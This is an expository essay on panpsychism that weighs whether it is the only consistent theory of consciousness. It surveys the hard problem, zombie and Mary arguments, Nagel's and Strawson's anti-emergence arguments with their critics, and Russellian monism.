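# Panpsychism: Is It the Only Consistent Theory of Consciousness, and What Does It Cost?

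## The hard problem of consciousness and what panpsychism claims

Panpsychism is the view that consciousness is a fundamental feature of the world, like mass and electric charge, and is present throughout nature. Most panpsychists place it in the smallest parts of matter, so that an electron has some extremely simple kind of experience. A few start from the universe as a whole instead. Versions of the view go back to ancient Greece, but current interest comes from dissatisfaction with physicalism and dualism, two better-known accounts of how minds fit into the physical world. Some defenders argue that panpsychism, though most people find it odd at first, is the only consistent account of consciousness. Their argument depends on a particular idea of what consciousness is and why physics seems to leave it out.

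### Consciousness and the hard problem

In debates about panpsychism, "consciousness" means experience, which is more basic than being awake, paying attention or reflecting on oneself. Philosophers also call it phenomenal consciousness. Most philosophers in these debates take their definition from Thomas Nagel's *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974): an organism is conscious if there is "something that it is like to be" it. Tasting a lemon or having a toothache feels like something, but most people assume there is nothing it is like to be a teaspoon. Consciousness in this sense requires neither language nor intelligence, and a mouse in pain has it whether or not the mouse can think about its pain.

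Nagel chose bats because they are similar enough to us that nobody seriously doubts they have experience, but different enough that we can't imagine what it is like. Most bats find their way by shrieking and sensing the echoes. A zoologist could learn exactly how a bat's brain compares the shriek with the echo and still not know what that is like for the bat. Imagining having webbed arms and hanging upside down all day doesn't help, because it only shows what it would be like for a person to behave like a bat. Nagel concluded that nobody yet understood how experience could be physical, which is a weaker claim than that experience is non-physical, and harder to dismiss.

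The Australian philosopher David Chalmers, who named the hard problem of consciousness, distinguished it from the "easy problems" in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995). The easy problems include how the brain tells stimuli apart and combines information, how people can report their own mental states, and how waking differs from sleep. They are easy only by comparison, and Chalmers guessed that solving them would take a century or two. Each concerns a function, meaning a causal job that something does, and scientists explain a function by finding the mechanism that performs it.

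The hard problem of consciousness is to explain why experience accompanies physical processes at all. Genes pose no similar problem. Biologists wanted to know what stores hereditary information and passes it on, and they found that DNA does. Someone who accepted this but complained that nobody had explained why DNA is a *gene* would have misunderstood the word, because doing that job is all there is to being a gene. Seeing red is different. Light strikes the retina, the visual system distinguishes it from other light, and the person says "red" and stops the car. Even if neuroscientists explained every step of this process, it would still make sense to ask why a sensation of red comes with it, and why it doesn't happen with no feeling at all.

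In 1990 Francis Crick and Christof Koch proposed that neurons oscillating together at 35 to 75 hertz are the basis of consciousness, in part because the synchrony might let the brain bind an object's colour to its shape. Chalmers replied that even if they were right, their theory would explain binding but not why binding should feel like anything.

### Zombies and Mary

None of this yet shows that physicalism is false. Physicalism is the view that everything, including consciousness, is either physical or completely grounded in the physical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Panpsychism* illustrates this technical sense of "grounded" with a party at Bill's house. The party consists in the fact that Bill and his friends are dancing, drinking and so on. Given the dancing and drinking, there is guaranteed to be a party, which is not a further thing that they cause. Physicalists think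 that facts about experience are grounded in facts about the brain in this way.

The guarantee is what the best-known argument against them attacks. Imagine a being that matches a person atom for atom and behaves identically. It sniffs roasting coffee and says that it loves the smell. But it has no experience, and there is nothing it is like to be it. Philosophers call this a zombie, and hardly anyone thinks that zombies exist. Chalmers (2002), in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, sets out the argument that they cause trouble anyway:

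1. Zombies are conceivable: we can coherently imagine them, and no contradiction turns up even on reflection.
2. If zombies are conceivable, they are metaphysically possible. They could have existed, perhaps in a universe with different laws of nature.
3. If zombies are metaphysically possible, then consciousness is not physical.

The conclusion is that consciousness is not physical, so physicalism is false. The last premise is the least controversial. Saul Kripke, an American logician and philosopher, explained the idea behind it by asking whether God, after creating everything physical, had to do anything more to create consciousness. If a physical duplicate of our world could lack experience, the answer is yes, and the physical facts don't guarantee experience.

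Much of the dispute is over the other two premises, and it depends partly on how strictly we define "conceivable". In a loose sense, a person can conceive that the ratio of a circle's circumference to its diameter is a fraction of two whole numbers, though this is impossible. The argument therefore needs a stricter standard, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies* counts something as conceivable only if nobody could rule it out by reasoning alone. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett held that the idea of a zombie fails once we imagine one properly. On his account, consciousness is a large bundle of informational capacities, all of which a zombie would have, and people who think they have subtracted the experience have not imagined those capacities in enough detail.

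Many physicalists grant that zombies are conceivable but deny that this makes them possible. They compare the case to water. For most of history people could coherently suppose that water contained no hydrogen, yet water is H2O, and nothing that wasn't H2O would have been water. Perhaps pain is a brain state in the same way, and zombies only seem possible because our concepts of pain and of the brain state are different. Chalmers replies that someone with a complete physical description of the world could work out that the stuff in the lakes is H2O, whereas these physicalists admit that nobody could work out from such a description that a given brain state feels like pain. They therefore have to accept a link between brain and experience that nothing more basic explains, and elsewhere in science only fundamental laws are like that. The objection is fair, but some physicalists think that an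 identity (this just *is* that) never needed explaining.

The other standard argument concerns knowledge. Jackson (1982), in *The Qualia Problem*, describes Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black and white room. She learns all the physical information there is about what happens when people see ripe tomatoes or the sky. Jackson thought it obvious that she would learn something when she left the room and saw colour, namely what seeing it is like. He concluded that there is more to know than the physical information, "and Physicalism is false". C. D. Broad made a similar argument in 1925. He imagined an archangel with unlimited mathematical ability who could see the microscopic structure of ammonia but could not predict its smell.

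The usual reply is that Mary gains new knowledge without learning a new fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* gives the example of John, who is in Amsterdam but has forgotten that he is John and believes he is in Venice. He may still know that John is in Amsterdam. When he realises "I am in Amsterdam", he learns something, but he already knew the fact about where John is. On this reply, Mary similarly comes to know an old physical fact in a new way, from the inside. Other physicalists say that she gains an ability rather than new information.

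Jackson later changed his mind, and in *Postscript on Qualia* he accepts that the redness of our reds can in principle be deduced from enough information about the physical nature of our world. His change of mind doesn't refute the argument, but it suggests that the conviction that Mary must learn a new fact is shakier than it looked in 1982.

### Dualism and its difficulty

The obvious position for someone persuaded by the two arguments is dualism, the view that consciousness is fundamental and distinct from the physical. Its main difficulty is causal closure, the thesis that every physical event has a physical cause that is enough by itself to bring it about. When you touch a flame, signals travel along nerves, muscles contract, and your hand jerks away. If those physical events are enough to move the hand, and the pain is something over and above them, there is nothing left for the pain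 to cause.

This line of thought is also a main argument for physicalism. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science presents it, human behaviour has physical causes, and beliefs, desires and perceptions cause behaviour, so those mental states must be physical.

Dualists can answer in two ways. They can deny causal closure and hold that experience affects matter, but then they must show how physics allows this. Chalmers thinks this option is less hopeless than its reputation suggests, because on one disputed interpretation of quantum mechanics, conscious observation makes a physical system settle into a definite state. Alternatively, they can keep causal closure and accept that experience has no physical effects, a position called epiphenomenalism. On this view, the pain plays no part in moving your hand, and the sensation of red plays no part in your saying "I see red". Chalmers judges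 epiphenomenalism coherent but inelegant, and many people find it unbelievable.

### What panpsychists hold

Panpsychists agree with dualists that experience is real and basic, and with physicalists that it belongs to the same natural world that physicists study. Contemporary panpsychists claim less than the word's literal meaning, which is that everything has a mind. They attribute experience to fundamental things, but not thought. They start from the idea that human experience is very rich, a horse's less so and a mouse's less again, and they suppose that this decline continues through simpler things without reaching zero. They also need not hold that every object is conscious. A rock may have no experience of its own even though its fundamental parts do, much as a crowd of conscious people isn't a further conscious person.

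Two arguments have done the most to persuade people of this view. Nagel and the British philosopher Galen Strawson argued that mind could not intelligibly emerge from matter that entirely lacked it. Others, following Bertrand Russell, hold that physicists describe what matter does but not what it is in itself, and that experience may be that inner nature. Philosophers call this approach Russellian monism.

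Panpsychists disagree about how the experience of tiny things (microexperience) relates to the experience of people and animals (macroexperience). According to constitutive panpsychism, microexperience grounds macroexperience. Your present experience consists in the experiences of suitably arranged particles in your brain, as a party consists in the dancing and drinking. In one variant, the experience of the whole universe grounds macroexperience instead. According to emergent panpsychism, microexperiences cause your experience without making it up, and your mind is a new fundamental thing that arises from their interaction. The constitutive version fits easily with causal closure, but it faces the combination problem of how many tiny experiences could add up to one like ours. The emergent version avoids part of that problem, but it adds new fundamental things to the world. If these have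 causal powers of their own, scientists should in principle be able to detect them.

Panpsychism has a longer history than the recent debate suggests. In the seventeenth century Spinoza treated mind and matter as two aspects of a single substance, and Leibniz later took the world to consist of simple, mind-like units that he called monads. Panpsychism reached its high point in the nineteenth century. The American psychologist and philosopher William James leaned towards it late in life, although in 1890 he had written the objections that inspired today's combination problem. Alfred North Whitehead worked out the most elaborate twentieth-century version, in which the world consists of events, each with some faint degree of mentality. Interest collapsed from the 1930s because physicalism came to dominate the philosophy of mind and many philosophers distrusted metaphysics of any kind. Nagel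 published an argument for something like panpsychism in 1979, but it had little immediate effect. Interest revived after Chalmers expressed sympathy for the view in *The Conscious Mind* (1996) and Strawson argued for it outright in 2006. Panpsychists are now a growing minority among analytic philosophers.

### What "the only consistent theory" could mean

Taken as a claim in logic, the statement that panpsychism is the only internally consistent theory of consciousness means that panpsychism contains no contradiction and every rival does. The first half is plausible enough, since nothing in the idea of a very simple experience obviously rules out an electron having one. The second half is much harder to believe, and not all panpsychists believe it. Philip Goff, one of the view's most active defenders, writes in *Galileo, Panpsychism, and the Hard Problem of Consciousness* (2017) that denying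 the existence of consciousness is "a consistent (if rather implausible) view". Physicalists, likewise, generally think dualism is false on the evidence rather than logically impossible.

A more promising reading is that only panpsychism is compatible with all of the following claims, roughly stated: (1) consciousness exists; (2) physical facts of the familiar kind do not ground it; (3) every physical event has a sufficient physical cause; (4) experience makes a difference to what we do; and (5) experience doesn't arise inexplicably from ingredients that have nothing to do with it. Physicalists usually reject the second claim, and dualists reject the third or fourth. Chalmers (2013), in *Panpsychism and Panprotopsychism*, argues that one version of panpsychism fits the key premises of both the causal argument for physicalism and the conceivability argument for dualism. This is a real attraction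 of the view. But someone can reject one of the five claims without contradicting themselves, so this kind of consistency matters only to people who accept them all. Panprotopsychism, the view that matter has special properties that are not experiences but together make them up, is a close competitor, and Chalmers thinks the same argument supports it too.

A theory can be free of contradiction and fit every commitment on the list, yet explain very little. In the magazine Philosophy Now, Goff presents panpsychism as a research programme that explains human and animal consciousness in terms of simpler consciousness, and he takes the simplest consciousness as a postulate that nothing further explains. Every theory has some such starting point, and physicists don't explain why there is mass. Still, panpsychists treat the existence of experience as basic and offer to explain only how we come to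 have the kind we do. For that they need an account of how the experiences of particles yield the experience of a person, and no account so far has won general agreement even among panpsychists.

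## The argument that mind cannot emerge from what has no mind

Panpsychists want to hold five claims together, and their case against physicalism rests mostly on the one about emergence, which says that experience doesn't arise inexplicably from ingredients that have nothing to do with it. In the fifth century BCE, Anaxagoras denied that anything new in kind could come out of more basic things, and concluded that "everything is in everything". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares his reasoning with that of Nagel and Strawson, whose arguments are the main source of the view that panpsychism is the only option, though Nagel himself never went that far.

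### Nagel's four premises

Nagel set out his version in *Panpsychism* (1979), a short essay in his book *Mortal Questions*. It has four premises:

1. Material composition: people and other organisms consist of ordinary matter and nothing else.
2. Realism: mental states such as pain are real properties of the organism, since there is no soul to have them and they can't belong to nothing at all.
3. Non-emergence: all the properties of a complex thing, apart from its relations to other things, derive from the properties of its parts and from what the parts do to each other in that combination.
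4. Non-reduction: mental states are not physical properties, and physical properties alone don't imply them.

By realism, a toothache is a property of the person's body. By material composition, the body is made only of particles of ordinary matter, so by non-emergence the toothache must derive from the properties of those particles. But non-reduction rules out deriving it from their physical properties. So the particles must also have nonphysical properties, from which a toothache follows when enough particles are arranged in the right way. Nagel called this a kind of mental chemistry.

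So far the argument covers only the particles in living bodies. To extend it to all matter, Nagel imagines matter from another galaxy. Grass grows in it, a cow eats the grass, a pregnant woman drinks the cow's milk, and some of the matter ends up in her child's brain. Since any matter could take such a route, all matter must have these properties. This step works well for atoms but less well for the particles that physicists now count as fundamental. Brains consist of electrons and of the quarks and gluons inside protons and neutrons, whereas neutrinos pass through bodies without becoming part of them. Someone could accept all four premises and still deny that neutrinos have anything mental about them, unless they also assumed that all fundamental particles have the same inner nature.

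Nagel defends non-emergence with a view about causes. Many philosophers, taking themselves to follow David Hume, hold that causation is only regularity, so that heat causes boiling in the sense that boiling reliably follows heating. Nagel thinks a real cause makes its effect happen. Given what heat and water are, water at normal pressure can't get hotter than a certain point without boiling. Touching a hot pan obviously causes pain, so something must make the pain happen. Yet nothing mentioned in a physical description of the brain seems to do so. A complete list of which brain states go with which feelings wouldn't identify the cause either, because correlations are at best evidence of an underlying necessity. Nagel concludes that either pain has no causal explanation at all or the parts of the brain have undiscovered properties.

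Nagel classifies these properties as physical or mental by how we could infer them. Physicists began with things that anyone can observe, inferred mass and force to explain them, and went on to charge, fields and quantum states. A new property counts as physical if they reach it in the same way. Someone explaining only physical observations would never have grounds to infer a property that implies consciousness. (A person who infers from a drought that the rain god is angry has borrowed the idea from human psychology.) If we worked backwards from pain and colour instead, we might reach properties of matter that do imply consciousness, and those would be mental. But Nagel found it somewhat less implausible that both kinds of inference lead to the same basic properties, which explain both the physical and the mental and are themselves neither. He wrote that this "could still be called panpsychism".

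Most philosophers today would call Nagel's view panprotopsychism. Goff and others have read his essay that way, according to the abstract of *Pampsiquismo* (2023), a Portuguese translation. This fits the reading that Nagel presumed the components of a point of view would not have points of view themselves. Double (1983) objected in *Nagel's Argument That Mental Properties Are Nonphysical* that Nagel had no strong reason to accept even this view, since the properties where the two routes meet might well be physical.

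Nagel didn't endorse panpsychism. He thought each premise more plausible than its denial, though perhaps not more plausible than the denial of panpsychism. He was least sure of realism, because when a mouse is frightened it didn't seem to him that a small material object is frightened. He kept the premise because he saw nothing better to attribute the fear to. He also warned that he was arguing by elimination, and that nobody has reason to think we know all the possibilities. So he added panpsychism to the list of "hopelessly unacceptable" solutions to the mind-body problem.

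### Strawson's "real" physicalism

Strawson (2006) did not share this reluctance. He wrote *Realistic Monism*, subtitled *Why Physicalism Entails Panpsychism*, for people who already call themselves physicalists. He defines a physicalist as someone who thinks that every real, concrete phenomenon in the universe is physical. Experience is a real, concrete phenomenon, he argues, and its existence is more certain than anything else's, so a "real" physicalist must hold that experience, as we know it in having it, is itself physical. Strawson distinguishes this view from "physicSalism", the faith that the terms of physics can in principle capture the whole nature of everything. He thinks that anyone who claims to describe experience completely in functional or neurological terms is denying that it exists.

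Seventeen commentaries appeared with Strawson's paper in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* and then in a book, *Consciousness and Its Place in Nature*. Leopold Stubenberg, who reviewed the book, counted roughly seven commentators who thought that experience does reduce to the non-experiential, among them William Lycan, David Papineau and Jackson (by then a physicalist). Georges Rey accepted that this made him a denier of experience in Strawson's sense, but Lycan firmly rejected the label. When such critics ask what their accounts leave out, Strawson borrows the line about jazz attributed to Louis Armstrong, that if you have to ask, you'll never know. He admits that argument can go no further at that point. He therefore assumes non-reduction, as Nagel did, and the rest of his paper matters mainly to physicalists who share that assumption.

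Strawson thinks most of those physicalists also believe that matter is in itself wholly non-experiential. They therefore have to explain where experience comes from, and they usually say that it emerges when matter is organised in the right way. Strawson argues that experience can't emerge from such matter. If he is right, at least some of the "ultimates", his word for whatever physical reality is fundamentally made of (particles, fields, strings), must already involve experience.

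### Liquidity and experience

Physicalists often cite liquidity as an unproblematic example of emergence. No single H2O molecule is liquid, but a great many of them at the right temperature make a liquid. The molecules slide past one another instead of binding into a tight lattice, and this sliding is the liquidity. Strawson also gives the example of a thin sheet of viscous oil heated evenly from below, whose surface turns into an array of hexagonal cells of moving fluid. The pattern is new, but it follows from surface tension, viscosity and the other forces on the molecules.

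He thinks these cases are easy because the descriptions of the parts and of the whole use a single family of concepts: shape, size, mass, charge, number, position and motion. He calls such a set conceptually homogeneous. We start with facts about where molecules are and how they move, and end with facts about how a large quantity of them moves. The feel of water on the hand is different because it is an experience, and some of people's puzzlement about liquidity comes from confusing it with that feel.

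With experience, we would have to get from shape, mass and motion to the look of red, which is a different kind of property, so liquidity doesn't help us imagine how experience could emerge. Strawson's general demand is that if Y really emerges from X, then Y depends wholly on X, and there must be something about X in virtue of which Y arises. He calls emergence without such a basis brute, and others call it radical. He thinks that if we allow it anywhere, we can't rule out anything, including souls arising from matter and concrete things arising from abstract ones.

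An obvious reply is that vitalists in the nineteenth century thought living things couldn't come from lifeless matter, and the problem went away. Strawson, who calls this objection "very tired", answers that once we set aside the experience that some living things have, the rest of life, such as growth, digestion and reproduction, reduces smoothly to chemistry and physics. He argues that if a machine duplicated a child atom by atom, scientists could explain all of those functions in the duplicate but not its experience. He adds that many thinkers in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries already regarded animals as machines except in so far as they had experience. This answer will satisfy anyone who already accepts the hard problem, but it gives no new reason to accept it to a physicalist who doesn't.

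The general rule is the weaker part of the case. Strawson looks for an example as large as the jump from no experience to experience, and suggests things with size being made up of things with no size, or space coming from what isn't spatial. He takes these to be plainly impossible. But he acknowledges that many physicists believe sizeless entities do make up extended ones, and he quotes the physicist Brian Greene on the serious reasons for suspecting that spacetime isn't fundamental. He falls back on what he calls an argument from the guts, and adds that if space did turn out to emerge from the non-spatial, this would show only that the analogy wasn't of the right size. On that view, no discovery about anything other than experience could count against the rule, but examples from elsewhere can't support it either, so it depends entirely on the one case in dispute.

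### A basic law from brain to experience

Jackson suggested in his commentary that there may simply be a law of nature that whenever matter is arranged in a certain complex way, a certain kind of experience occurs. Colin McGinn and Fiona Macpherson made the related suggestion that experience might be as basic as space and time, yet attach only to things like brains. On their proposal, experience neither reduces to anything nor emerges from anything.

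Stubenberg doubts that Jackson's laws differ from brute emergence, because calling a law fundamental means that nothing further explains how it works. He is probably right, but it doesn't follow that there could be no such law. Strawson argues that there couldn't. He says that brute emergence would be a miracle every time it happened, yet would also happen in a perfectly lawlike way. Since a miracle by definition violates a law, he concludes that the idea contradicts itself. But this argument uses "miracle" in two senses. An experience that arose under a basic law would be a miracle only in the sense that the nature of the underlying matter wouldn't explain it. It would not break any law.

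Strawson also allows, for the sake of argument, that ultimates might have their basic properties for no reason. A defender of basic laws can ask him to allow the same of those laws. Nobody can say why electrons have the charge they do, and physicists don't count this as magic.

Strong emergence is the appearance of a new fundamental property under an extra law. Someone who knew both the parts and the law could predict the new property, so a ban on radical emergence doesn't by itself exclude strong emergence. Excluding it also requires Nagel's view that causes necessitate their effects through their own natures. Nagel wrote that a person who denies non-emergence accepts irreducible laws connecting complex bodily states with mental states, and he said only that he didn't believe the world was like that.

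The basic laws that physicists know concern a few simple quantities, such as charge and distance, so a basic law about the arrangement of billions of neurons would look very odd beside them. Accepting such a law would also mean giving up physicalism, because the physical facts would no longer guarantee experience without it. In his *Reply to Commentators* (2006), Strawson stresses that his argument is conditional and has the form "if you accept physicalism, you also have to accept this". Sam Coleman, one of the two panpsychist commentators, pointed out that the argument assumes "smallism", the view that the facts about the smallest things determine all the others. Strawson replied that he was entitled to the assumption because his physicalist audience shares it.

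That is a fair answer to a physicalist, but it does not work against a dualist, who can accept Jackson's law. To reach "only panpsychism", Strawson needs a separate case against dualism. He says that there has never been a good argument for two kinds of substance. He also holds that one kind of thing cannot coherently have two irreducibly different kinds of property, because there is no real distinction between a thing and its properties, so two such kinds of property would mean two kinds of thing. Stubenberg thinks this premise is too controversial to worry many property dualists. He suggests that traditional dualists may benefit most from Strawson's work, since readers who find panpsychism incredible will look for an alternative.

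### Unintelligible to us, or unintelligible?

Strawson insists that his demand has nothing to do with human understanding. He speaks of what would be "intelligible to God", meaning that something in the nature of the base must account for what emerges. That definition is clear enough, but the evidence that nothing in non-experiential matter could account for experience is that people can't see how it would, and several commentators focused on this. Peter Simons thought it presumptuous to infer from our present failure that there can be no natural emergence. Catherine Wilson revived the question, put to Descartes by his seventeenth-century critics, of how he could know that God hadn't given certain bodies the power to think. In *Experience and the Physical* (2006), David Rosenthal agrees with Strawson that experiences are a special case of the physical, as cows are of animals, but points out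 that we don't know the laws that govern experiences. Once we do, he suggests, their emergence may seem no stranger than that of liquidity.

Peter Carruthers and Elizabeth Schechter touched on the reply, which physicalists also make to the zombie argument, that the gap lies only between our concepts. This reply bears directly on Strawson's demand for homogeneity, because he requires a set of *notions* to be homogeneous, and two unconnected notions can pick out a single thing.

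Strawson would answer that experience isn't like this, because to have an experience is to know something of what it is in itself. Papineau and Rey doubted that introspection shows us so much. Goff used Strawson's claim against panpsychism. If I fully grasped the nature of my experience, it could hardly turn out to consist of the experiences of billions of tiny subjects, none of which I notice. In reply, Strawson accepted that we know the nature of our experiences only in certain respects. This protects panpsychism from Goff's objection, but it also helps physicalists, who can suggest that the wholly ordinary physical make-up of an experience is among the aspects hidden from the person who has it.

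The Australian philosopher Daniel Stoljar charged Strawson with incoherence. Strawson says that we are profoundly ignorant of what matter is like, which makes room for experience in it, but he also claims to know what non-experiential matter can't do, which lets him rule out emergence. Strawson replied that he is "not a radical Ignorantist" and that the intuition against emergence keeps its force despite our ignorance. The two claims don't contradict each other outright, as Stoljar later granted, because Strawson needs to know only that non-experiential matter has no experience in it, whatever else is true of it. But then the intuition has to hold for every possible kind of non-experiential matter, including kinds that nobody has conceived of, and it is hard to see what could justify assuming that.

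### From proto-experience to experience

Even if all of Nagel's premises are true, they show at most that matter has properties beyond the ordinary physical ones, and that experience results from the right combinations of them. Those properties might be very simple experiences, but they could equally be something that is not itself experience, as panprotopsychists hold. Panprotopsychists can accept the ban on radical emergence, because they think experience arises in virtue of something about these properties.

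Strawson tries to close the gap with a dilemma about the word "proto-experiential". If it means "already experiential, though very unlike our experience", his opponent has conceded the point. If it means "not experiential, but just what is needed for experience", he asks how anything wholly non-experiential could be suited to produce experience. McGinn rejected most of the paper's conclusion but agreed with him here, calling the appeal to proto-experience "weaselly". But the question is only as strong as the intuition behind it, which Strawson says is unargued. He admits that he has nothing more to say to someone who questions whether emergence from the wholly non-experiential is impossible, beyond indirect support from Occam's razor. He thinks there is no evidence for wholly non-experiential matter, so positing it only creates a problem.

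He has one further argument, against the idea that experiential and non-experiential things both come from underlying neutral properties. When we explain liquidity, he says, we show that no really new properties are involved. If experience came from a neutral base in the same way, it wouldn't be a new property either, and so it must have been present all along. But the comparison supports the opposite conclusion, because the molecules in water had their shapes and forces all along, and no one concludes that each molecule was liquid.

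Even if we grant all this, Strawson has shown only that some ultimates involve experience, which he calls micropsychism. A physicalist could propose that only electrically charged particles do. Strawson answers that he "would bet a lot against" such radical variety at the fundamental level, and that it would amount to a form of dualism. He then assumes for the rest of the paper that micropsychism is panpsychism. The bet is reasonable, and many physicists share his preference for uniformity, but it doesn't show that the alternative is inconsistent.

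In his reply to the commentators, Strawson went further. Having given up on the word "physical", he asked how a monist, who believes in one basic kind of reality, could accept both experiential and non-experiential being. If there is only one kind, experience is certainly of that kind, and nothing experiential can also be non-experiential, then nothing non-experiential exists. Strawson called this "pure panpsychism" and thought it arguably the only respectable version. But he admitted he was fond of an alternative, which he associates with Spinoza, on which all reality is both experiential and non-experiential. Many philosophers think this violates the law of non-contradiction, but he was willing to believe that it is true and beyond our understanding. Goff objected that our experience would emerge from the particles' experience just as unintelligibly as from dead matter. Strawson replied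 that an unintelligible step from experience to experience is not nearly as bad as one from dead matter to experience.

Strawson later put his thesis more modestly, arguing in *Mind and Being* (2016) that there are compelling reasons to favour panpsychism over all other positive proposals about the fundamental nature of concrete reality. One can accept this and still grant that some of the other proposals are consistent.

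According to its catalogue summary, the book's 2024 second edition has seven new postscripts in which Strawson and some of the original commentators update their thinking. Strawson's *Curriculum Vitae* lists his own postscript with the subtitle *panpsychism, archepsychism, pantachepsychism*. The new terms come from the Greek for "first principle" and "everywhere", which suggests that he now separates the question of whether mind is fundamental from the question of whether it is found in everything. *Why philosophers get panpsychism badly wrong*, a blog essay, reports that Goff, who in 2006 thought the problem of combining small experiences fatal to panpsychism, has changed his mind and now talks of moving from a picture of particles to one of fields. It also quotes William Seager's postscript, in which he considers whether a more primitive "presence" is what is everywhere. Seager allows that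 one might describe this presence as infinitesimal sparks of consciousness, and wonders whether the difference is only verbal.

In *Underestimating the World*, a follow-up to his commentary, Stoljar agrees with Strawson that if our consciousness derives from other things, those things must have a nature that yields it. He still denies that this begins to show that panpsychism is true. At best, he says, it shows panprotopsychism, which he considers a misleading name for the modest idea that the world contains basic elements that can combine into consciousness, just as it contains elements that can combine into chicken salt. Nagel's premises, if true, establish a stronger claim, because he argued that no extension of physics could ever include the missing properties. Stoljar thinks that if we are as ignorant of matter as Strawson says, we lose our reason for believing this.

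## The argument from the unknown inner nature of matter

Stoljar used our ignorance of matter against Strawson, but panpsychists can also use it to support their view. They argue that physicists could finish their work without ever learning what matter is in itself, and they propose that the missing part is experience. The modern form of the idea dates from 1927, when the philosopher Bertrand Russell published *The Analysis of Matter*. The astronomer Arthur Eddington independently presented very similar ideas in lectures he gave that year and published in 1928.

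### What physicists leave out

Physicists describe an electron partly by its mass and its negative charge. They explain mass by saying that things with mass resist acceleration and attract one another, and charge by saying that electrons repel other electrons and attract protons. These explanations cover what the electron does, and a more advanced textbook would only describe its behaviour more exactly. As Chalmers puts it, physicists tell us what the mass role is, but not what property plays that role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russellian Monism* quotes a late book in which Russell wrote that the equations of physics give only abstract properties of changes, and that "physics is silent" about what changes.

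Eddington argued that physics leaves the inner nature of matter unknown because physicists learn about things through instruments. A grocer who weighs a bag of flour learns how far the bag moves a pointer. A laboratory balance would give a finer reading, but that reading would also be an effect of the flour on something else. Eddington thought all our knowledge of the objects of physics consists of pointer readings and similar indications.

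One objection is that physicists also describe shapes, and a ball's roundness seems to belong to the ball in itself. The American philosopher Derk Pereboom answers by adapting a distinction from Leibniz and Kant. A ball is round because the parts of its surface are all the same distance from its centre, so its roundness consists in relations between its parts. The shapes of those parts consist in relations between smaller parts, and so on. Leibniz used this reasoning against Descartes, who held that matter is simply extension in three dimensions. Leibniz thought that a real thing must have some nature that doesn't consist in relations between its parts. Philosophers still dispute whether Pereboom's distinction, or any other, separates what physicists describe from what they leave out as cleanly as the argument requires.

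### Powers all the way down

Philosophers call a property a disposition, or power, if it consists only in what a thing would do in certain circumstances. A glass is fragile, for example, if it would break when struck. It would break because of its molecular structure, and philosophers call a property of this underlying kind categorical. Russell's followers believe that the most basic powers in physics, such as mass and charge, also have underlying categorical properties. These properties are what they mean by matter's inner nature, or quiddity.

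Dispositional essentialists disagree. They hold that the fundamental properties are pure dispositions, so a complete account of how an electron would behave in every situation is a complete account of its nature. The standard argument against them, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that this leads to a regress. We know what flammability is only if we know what burning is, because flammability gives rise to burning. Likewise, we know what any disposition X is only if we know what X gives rise to. If all properties are dispositions, this will be another disposition, Y, which we can understand only by knowing what Y gives rise to, and so on for ever. Even an all-knowing being could not then understand what any of these properties is. Russell complained that on this view "all the things in the world will merely be each other's washing".

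It may seem suspicious that philosophical argument alone could tell us so much about matter. Goff replies in a blog post, *The Simplicity Argument for Panpsychism* (2017), that Galileo used purely philosophical argument to refute Aristotle's view that heavier objects fall faster. But philosophers don't agree that the regress argument works, which weakens the comparison.

Defenders of pure dispositions can reply that we don't need to understand one property before we understand the next. If someone erased all the names from a railway map, we could still identify every station by its connections, provided the network was irregular enough. Powers might get their identities from their places in a pattern in the same way, and Alexander Bird, a dispositional essentialist, has defended a reply of this kind. It explains well enough how one power could differ from another. It does less to remove the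 suspicion behind Russell's joke, that a pattern of powers has to be a pattern of something.

Defenders of powers could also argue that the regress ends in changes of position. The effects of charge include the movement of charged things, and distance and motion may not be powers. A Russellian would answer that positions are relations between things, and that we still don't know what those things are.

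Structuralists accept this result. They hold that there is nothing but structure, and that we expect something to *have* the structure only because we are used to things like tables and chairs. James Ladyman and Don Ross, among others, have defended a view of this sort. Structuralists can point out that physicists' predictions would be the same without inner natures. Chalmers calls such views respectable and doesn't think it obvious that there must be inner natures. He claims only that a picture of the world that includes them is coherent and that there is little clear evidence against it.

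That is a modest claim, and it leaves dispositional essentialism and structuralism as consistent positions. Goff and Coleman offer a fallback in *Russellian Monism*. Even if a world of pure dispositions is possible, it couldn't contain experience if the arguments from zombies and from Mary are sound, because dispositions then can't ground experience. This may be right, but it makes the argument depend on the case against physicalism. The gap in physics had looked like an independent reason to accept inner natures, one that could persuade someone with no interest in consciousness.

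### Experience as the inner nature

Russellian monism combines two claims. The first is that physical scientists describe only how matter behaves, not the categorical properties that underlie its behaviour. The second is that these properties account for consciousness. A dualist could accept the first claim and reject the second by holding that matter's inner nature has nothing to do with minds. Scholars disagree about whether Russell himself ever held the whole view.

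In the panpsychist form of Russellian monism, the hidden properties are experiences. On Goff's view, a quark's mass and charge *are* forms of consciousness, which physicists identify by what they do. He warns that picturing a quark with some faint feeling alongside its mass and charge is dualist. Since mass comes in amounts, Chalmers suggests that whatever plays the role of mass would have to be some quantity of experience. Nobody can say what it is like to have mass, or how this differs from what it is like to have charge. Goff replies that a broad framework takes time to fill in, as getting from Darwin's principles to modern genetics took decades.

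The proposal is attractive because it addresses two problems at once. Physics leaves the inner nature of matter unknown, and we know that experience exists but can't find a place for it in the physical description. The physicalist Alyssa Ney, setting aside her disbelief in the theses that lead to the proposal, called it "at least as bold and exciting" as Newton's idea that earthly and heavenly bodies obey the same laws.

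### The simplicity argument

Even if matter has an inner nature, we need a reason to think that it is experience. Eddington's reason was that in one case he knew more than the pointer readings. A scientist could take readings of Eddington's brain, but Eddington also knew from the inside that consciousness lay behind them. Since physicists tell us nothing about what lies behind other readings, he thought it rather silly to assume that something alien to mind lies behind them and then wonder where mind comes from.

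Goff develops this into what he calls the simplicity argument. If dualism is false, then living brains, which are material, have an inner nature that involves consciousness. Neither physics nor introspection gives us any clue about the inner nature of anything else, including the parts of brains. The simplest hypothesis is that the rest of matter is like brains in this respect, and we would need a reason to suppose that matter has two kinds of inner nature. Goff compares this with the choice between Einstein's special relativity and the earlier theory of the physicist Hendrik Lorentz. The two make the same predictions, and Lorentz's fits common sense better because it keeps absolute time, but almost all physicists preferred Einstein's because it was simpler and more elegant.

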